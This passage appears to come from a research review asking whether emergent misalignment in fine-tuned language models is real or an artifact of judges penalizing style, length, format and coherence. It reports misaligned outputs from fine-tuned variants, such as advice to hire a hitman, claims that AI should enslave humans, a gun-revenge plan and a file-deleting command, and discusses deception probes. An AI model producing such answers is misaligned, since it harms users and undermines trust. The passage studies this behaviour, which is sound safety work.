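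Surprise probably doesn't explain the whole effect. A commenter reworded the same dataset in the language of mystical philosophy, which gave a starting loss of about 7, and found less misalignment than with the scatological version. Another commenter, who worked on the original emergent misalignment research, noted that even harmless fine-tuning can produce misaligned answers to these questions 1–2% of the time, so a rate that low isn't evidence that the tone had an effect.

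### Known answers and open questions

A judge that penalizes crude language can score a harmless answer to an open question below the cutoff for misalignment. Tasks with known answers reduce this bias but don't eliminate it. If a quiz asks for the capital of France, the judge will mark a crudely worded "Paris" correct unless it ignores the answer key.

| Training data | How the test scores answers | Comparison variant | Main remaining doubt |
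|---|---|---|---|
| Warm answers | Against a known answer | Cold answers | Whether warmth or validation caused the errors |
| Profane answers | Rating, then the author's reading | The model's own clean answers | How much any unusual data would have done |
| Unpopular tastes | Rating | Popular tastes | Whether disagreeable answers were harmful |

The warmth study gives the best evidence of a real change in behaviour, but only for accuracy and agreement with false beliefs. Researchers could combine the two kinds of test for the profane variant. If it also made more mistakes on medical questions than a variant trained on equally unusual but polite text, the judge's penalty for swearing could not explain all of its low scores. Scoring plain rewrites of its open answers would then show how much that penalty does explain, provided the rewrites kept any malice in the originals.

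The two cases also need opposite treatment in a study of many variants. Adjusting the judge's scores for profanity would correct an error, at least for most of the 75 answers, but adjusting an error rate for warmth would hide wrong answers that users received.

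## Does emergent misalignment remain when style is taken into account?

Learning to swear lowered a variant's scores mostly because the judge penalized the profanity, although a few answers would have been malicious in any wording. Variants trained on insecure code or bad advice could also score low mainly because of odd or hostile wording. If so, emergent misalignment would reflect how judges score style more than how the models behave. There is fairly strong evidence against this for the largest effects, but much less evidence on whether separate traits would still change together if every variant wrote in the same style.

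### Holding the training style fixed

The insecure-code answers that Betley and colleagues used for training consist of code alone, without a word of explanation. Training on them could easily change how a model writes, so a comparison with the original GPT-4o can't separate style from content. Their other variants are more useful for this:

| Training data | Style of the training answers | Similar misalignment? |
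|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Code only | Yes |
| Secure code | Code only | No |
| Insecure code that the user asked for | Same answers as in the first row | No |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Not matched | No |

In the third row, the user explicitly asks for code with security holes, for a purpose such as teaching. The training answers are the same as in the first row, so if their style caused the misalignment, this variant should have become misaligned too. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent behind the answers matters. They don't report the length or tone of the variants' own answers, which may still have differed. But some of the insecure-code variant's answers would be bad in any tone, such as those that recommend hiring a hitman or say that AI should enslave humans.

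The researchers also trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences. GPT-4o had written the sequences under an instruction to be evil, which the researchers left out of the training data. Numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to some questions, even though a list of numbers has no tone to copy. Control models trained on numbers that GPT-4o had written without the instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, gave almost no misaligned answers.

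Variants trained on advice provide another check, because both their training answers and their test answers are prose. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* introduced datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that training on these datasets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. These variants are also more coherent than those trained on insecure code, according to earlier work cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

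The bad advice can sound friendly. One example tells a kayaker heading for rapids that a helmet and life jacket "aren't strictly necessary" as long as the kayak is sturdy. A model might learn cheerful overconfidence from such advice, but it probably wouldn't learn the hostile tone that a judge is most likely to mistake for misalignment.

In twelve of thirteen cases, the harmless-answer controls of Domingues and colleagues used the same prompts as the misaligned variants. They measured each change as a share of the largest possible increase in bad behaviour, so 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer now shows the behaviour. The average was 0.23 for the misaligned variants and −0.02 for all the controls.

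The remaining dataset, insecure code, had a secure-code control with the same subject and format but different prompts. Ministral-3-14B reached 0.275 when trained on this control, higher than the average misaligned variant. No other control exceeded 0.09. Domingues and colleagues treat this result as a possible confound, since training on any kind of code may have caused part of that model's shift.

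Rao and colleagues found that matched prompts can still produce answers of different lengths. In their experiment, the difference in length had masked misalignment rather than creating it.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025), a study of misalignment linked to reasoning, split its training data by word count, sentence complexity, share of long words and density of formal connectives. Training on the low or high end of any of these measures changed the misalignment rate by only 1–2%. The gap between the target data and the control data remained in every case. For example, when the training examples were the grammatically simplest ones, the misalignment rate was 68% with the target data and 43% with the control data.

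### Answers in code

Answer format can greatly change a variant's misalignment rate. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in JSON, the insecure-code variant of GPT-4o gave significantly more misaligned answers. Asking for answers as Python strings raised the rate in every insecure-code model they tested, including some that showed no misalignment on the ordinary questions. The variants trained on number sequences were most misaligned when the questions came with instructions that resembled their training prompts.

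The results with number sequences make it unlikely that the judge was just penalizing strange formats. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in any of the formats, and the control variants gave almost none. The format seems to have changed the content of the misaligned variants' answers. If researchers rewrote those answers in plain prose before grading them, as in the two-by-two comparison of content and style, they would attribute the harm to content even though the format had triggered it.

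In another experiment, the judge did confuse format with misalignment. Base models fine-tuned on code answered every question with code, so Betley and colleagues embedded the questions in a small web application. A model might then list harmless things it would do as ruler of the world but include a command that deletes every file. The judge usually rated such answers both coherent and misaligned. The researchers regarded the command as a leftover from the training task, so they raised the coherence cutoff from 50 to 95 to remove these answers. They confirmed by hand that most of the remaining misaligned answers contained something worse than bad code.

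According to Domingues and colleagues, Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025) shows that the misalignment rate reported for open-weight models is also highly sensitive to response format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* describes an experiment with bad medical advice, unpopular tastes and insecure code in which changing the format of the training prompts, but not their content, could strongly affect how much misalignment the training produced.

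If one study reports a 20% misalignment rate and another reports 5%, the difference may come from their different formats. Format is much less likely to explain a gap between two model variants that answer the same questions in the same format.

### Tests that don't depend on the variant's prose

Betley and colleagues also used a pivotal-token test, in which, as in the fixed-choice test, the variant can't write in its own style. The test supplies the start of an answer, up to the point where an aligned and a misaligned version diverge, and compares the probabilities the variant assigns to the next token of each version.

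They ran both tests throughout the training of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. For about 40 steps, the probabilities changed quickly whether the training code was secure or insecure. After that, the probability of misaligned choices rose steadily in the insecure-code variants but levelled off or fell in the secure-code variants. The early change presumably comes from training on code in general. Without the secure-code variants, researchers might have mistaken it for a sign of misalignment.

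Tests with known answers give similar evidence. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found that misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 19.5 on TruthfulQA. Betley and colleagues had also found marked differences on TruthfulQA and on Machiavelli, which tests whether models violate ethical norms in social decisions.

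The increase was 13.4 points on Schreiber and Goldstein's own benchmark, which consists of 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A variant of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed the betrayal sentence with "end the friendship", while the insecure-code variant completed it with a plan to hunt the person down with a gun. A completed sentence has little room for greetings, headings or caveats, and rewording the plan politely would not make it harmless.

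The same study suggests that emergent misalignment is less common than the best-known results imply. Of twelve open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code counterparts in both training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that the original researchers chose their eight questions because the answers were interesting. GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

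The order in which behaviours change is further evidence against a purely stylistic explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that changes in alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour during such training, and that alignment deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. If low alignment scores were only a reaction to style, they should have appeared when the style changed.

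Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar delay in DeepSeek-V3.1. After 8 of 40 training steps, the model had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task but was not significantly more misaligned than the secure-code variant. Its alignment then fell sharply in the run they plotted.

Measuring a model's internal activity does not necessarily avoid the problem of style. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity. Both wrongly flagged as deceptive at least 87% of false statements that misled nobody, such as sarcastic remarks and an actor's scripted lines. They flagged fewer than 36% of cases in which the model translated or paraphrased a lie from a story. Internal evidence for a shared misaligned disposition therefore also needs controls for tone.

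### What a cutoff protects against

Any style penalty lowers a variant's average score, but with the usual cutoff of 30, an answer whose content merits 85 would count as misaligned only if the penalty exceeded 55 points. If a judge took 10 points off every answer from a variant that had become curt, the variant's average would fall by 10 points, but answers that merited 85 would still score 75. A mild dislike of the variant's style is therefore a poor explanation for a rise in the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 20%.

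Penalties can exceed 55 points, as when the harmless but profane description of a seed vault mentioned earlier scored only 10. A cutoff therefore protects well against a judge's preference for longer or neater answers, but much less well against a strong reaction to offensive language.

The protection is also one-sided, because a pleasant style can hide misalignment more easily than a slightly unpleasant style can make an acceptable answer count as misaligned. An answer with bad content is never more than 30 points below the cutoff, so a small bonus can lift it over. If a harmful answer merits 22 and the judge adds 10 points for courtesy, it no longer counts as misaligned.

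Many answers can score close to the cutoff. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the answers of a variant trained on a legal dataset, its misalignment rate was 26.9% counting only scores below 30 and 42.0% counting scores of exactly 30 as well. About 15% of the answers had therefore scored exactly 30, probably because judges tend to give round numbers. Under the second rule, a one-point bonus for style would have removed all of those answers from the count.

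A better method is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. For the legal variant, this gave 32.7% under either rule. Domingues and colleagues also score answers this way. Averaging removes the cluster at 30 but doesn't correct any bias in the judge. A five-point penalty would still push answers that merit 30 to 35 below the threshold.

The choice of judge can matter even more when the rates are low. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless but unusual datasets, one of unpopular tastes and one of scatological answers, and had two models judge the same outputs:

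| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes | 3.7% | 8.0% | 5.9% |
| Scatological answers | 3.2% | 5.2% | 4.5% |

They compare the rates in the last column with the 4.0% that an earlier study found after training on misaligned code. With a small model, a rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that malicious training data had any special effect. Unusual data of any kind could produce that rate, and part of it could come from the judge.

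Schreiber and Goldstein compared average scores, which mild style penalties affect more. On a scale of 0 to 10, the insecure-code variants of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse than the secure-code variants in the two runs. For Qwen3-235B, the differences were 1.0 and 1.2 points. Counting misaligned answers led to the same conclusions about which models were affected. A mild style penalty could plausibly explain much of a one-point difference, but it is unlikely to explain much of a difference of three or four points.

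### What the coherence filter removes

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns that, without a coherence filter, the misalignment rate rises whenever a model becomes less fluent. But the filter can also select answers by style.

In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the judge's prompt describes a perfectly coherent answer as "clear, relevant, well-structured", so a blunt or rambling answer might lose points for its structure, whatever it recommends. Similarly, the prompt for the alignment score describes a perfectly aligned answer as helpful as well as safe and ethical, so a very short answer could lose points for not being especially helpful, even if it is safe.

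Rao et al. and Gupta et al. use a narrower definition of coherence, based mainly on whether the model understood the question. But they still give rambling as an example of an answer that deserves 50, and an answer needs more than 50 to pass.

Dropping answers can raise or lower the misalignment rate. Suppose 100 of a variant's 1,000 answers are misaligned. If the misaligned answers tend to ramble, the filter might drop 60 of them and 90 harmless ones. The reported rate would then be 40 ÷ 850, or 4.7%, instead of 10%. If the filter instead dropped 400 harmless answers and no misaligned ones, the rate would be 100 ÷ 600, or 16.7%.

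The possible error grows with the number of answers dropped. For unpopular tastes, 54 of the 918 coherent answers were misaligned, a rate of 5.9%. The filter dropped the other 282 of the 1,200 answers. The rate among all 1,200 would be between 4.5%, if none of the dropped answers was misaligned, and 28%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide for such a small rate. In one set of measurements in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, every answer from the fine-tuned variants passed the filter, so the filter could not have affected those rates.

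Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the share of coherent answers by 23 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by 27 in Qwen3-8B. When they recalculated their results using only questions for which both the original model and the variant had usable scores, the new results correlated perfectly with the old ones, so a changed mix of questions did not cause the shifts. The coherence filter could still favour some styles, because they sampled ten answers to each question and the variant's answers that passed the filter may not be typical of the ten.

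### How much of the co-movement could be style?

No published study seems to have recalculated the correlations between fine-tuned variants' trait scores after controlling for length or style. Domingues and colleagues have the most suitable data, which cover eight behaviours in 104 variants. They track capability, coherence and refusals as possible confounders, but not length or tone. Adding length would be easy, since a program could count the words in their roughly five million scored answers. The longest answers would be hard to compare, though, because the researchers limited every answer to 600 tokens.

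The study subtracted each training dataset's average score, which already removes some of the influence of style. If a dataset of short answers made all eight models equally curt, and curtness lowered each model's score by the same number of points, the subtraction would cancel that effect, but not any differences in how much of the style each model learned. A model that learns more from its training data probably picks up more of both the bad content and the style.

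It is possible to calculate how strong the remaining style effect would have to be. If eight scores all correlate with one another at r, the main direction of change accounts for (1 + 7r) ÷ 8 of their total variance. Domingues and colleagues found 77.5%, which corresponds to r = 0.74. Now suppose that style accounts for a share s of the variance in every score and always pushes the scores the same way. Controlling for style would then leave a partial correlation of (r − s) ÷ (1 − s):

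| Share of each score's variance due to style | Correlation left after controlling for style | Variance along the main direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 77.5% |
| 10% | 0.71 | 75% |
| 25% | 0.66 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.49 | 55% |
| 74% | 0 | 12.5% |

If style accounted for a quarter of the variance in every score, controlling for it would hardly change the co-movement. To explain it fully, style would have to account for about three-quarters of the variance in all eight scores, which seems unlikely because each behaviour has its own questions and rubric. This calculation is rough because the real correlations are not all equal, but it shows that a moderate style effect is not enough to explain the co-movement.

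For comparison, when Sunkavalli's judges graded several qualities of the same essay, the correlation attributable to the halo effect averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the judge. If eight scores were correlated with each other at 0.26, the main direction would account for about 35% of their variance. Essays are very different from trait evaluations, but this suggests that a judge's general impression can create a noticeable common pattern that accounts for less than 77.5% of the variance.

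The behaviours also differ in how much a judge's taste could affect them. For four of the eight, the judge compares the answer with a reference, such as a correct fact. For the other four, the judge decides how harmful the answer is, with refusals counted as safe. If tone caused the common pattern, the second group should follow it more closely. This table shows how strongly each behaviour's shift correlates with the average shift of all the behaviours:

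| Judged against a reference | Correlation | Judged for harm | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.92 | Abusive content | 0.91 |
| Discrimination | 0.90 | Anti-human sentiment | 0.89 |
| Sycophancy | 0.74 | Dangerous content | 0.80 |
| Deception | 0.65 | Weapons of mass destruction | 0.59 |

The correlations average 0.80 in both groups. Each behaviour is part of the overall average, which raises all eight correlations somewhat, but that affects both groups. A model that has lost some knowledge would also do worse on the reference questions without being less honest, but changes in capability correlated only weakly with shifts in these four behaviours, at −0.27 for hallucination and closer to zero for the others.

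Style can still affect answers that the judge compares with a reference. The discrimination questions describe two people and ask which of them did something, but the text doesn't say, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A variant that has learned to give short, direct answers might name one of the two instead. Han found a small effect of this kind in a fixed-choice test in Korean. Training on short, plain answers made the model slightly more likely to name someone, while training on the original model's own long answers made it slightly less likely, a difference of 2.3 percentage points.

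Training on one bad behaviour also makes others more common. Domingues and colleagues trained the eight models on sycophantic answers and measured five other behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. On average, the rates rose by 33% of the gap between their starting level and 100%. Training on false answers had nearly the same effect, at 31%. Sycophantic answers are normally pleasant in tone, so their style alone seems unlikely to explain higher scores for abusive content or discrimination.

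### Estimates from related studies

A few studies have measured how much of a change in a single score is associated with response length, and the share varies widely. Only some of these studies involve fine-tuning, and none of them measure correlations between traits.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses a judge to compare how much usefulness models lose through safety training in different languages. When the researchers kept only pairs of answers in which neither was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, the gap between languages shrank by roughly 30%. They attribute that part of the gap to the information in longer answers.

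In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), researchers blocked a direction in a model's internal activity that they had linked to empathy. The model's answers shrank from about 100 words to 66, and a judge gave them lower scores for the cognitive side of empathy. Most of this drop disappeared after the researchers controlled for length and for the prompt. A separate classifier that did not reward length also gave lower scores, and its drop remained. The change was therefore probably real, but the judge's scores overstated it. Studies of fine-tuned variants would benefit from a second scoring method that does not reward length.

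In *PRISM-X* (2026), fine-tuning on people's preferences made answers substantially longer and, on a scale of 1 to 10, raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46. The researchers controlled for length when analysing which answers people preferred, but only for topic and participant when estimating how fine-tuning changed each trait. Longer answers have more room for compliments, personal questions and details, so length could account for part of each increase.

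Han comes closest to directly estimating how much of a fine-tuned variant's change is due to length. Han measured how often a model giving investment guidance included warnings without being asked, such as that customers could lose their money. Training on short, plain answers reduced this rate by about 22 percentage points. Han then assigned the same response lengths to the original model and the variant. The gap was 3–5 points at 400 characters or more, and there was no detectable gap at 200 characters or fewer. Length therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths or more of the drop.

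This estimate has two weaknesses. Han could not confirm afterwards which model had produced each set of answers, because the program recorded only the name of the model it had requested. Agreement between two automatic detectors of warnings also varied by model, from 0.44 to 0.99.

Length explained far less in Ibrahim and colleagues' study of warm models, where controlling for it reduced a 7.4-point rise in errors by less than half a point. The difference makes sense because a warning makes an answer longer, while a factual error need not change its length. Length may therefore account for a large share of the change in caution but a small share of the change in factual accuracy, even in the same variant.

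A trait can also improve when answers are short. When Han later trained the model specifically to include financial warnings, the new answers were shorter, but the warnings were 60 to 82 percentage points more common than in the original model at every assigned length.
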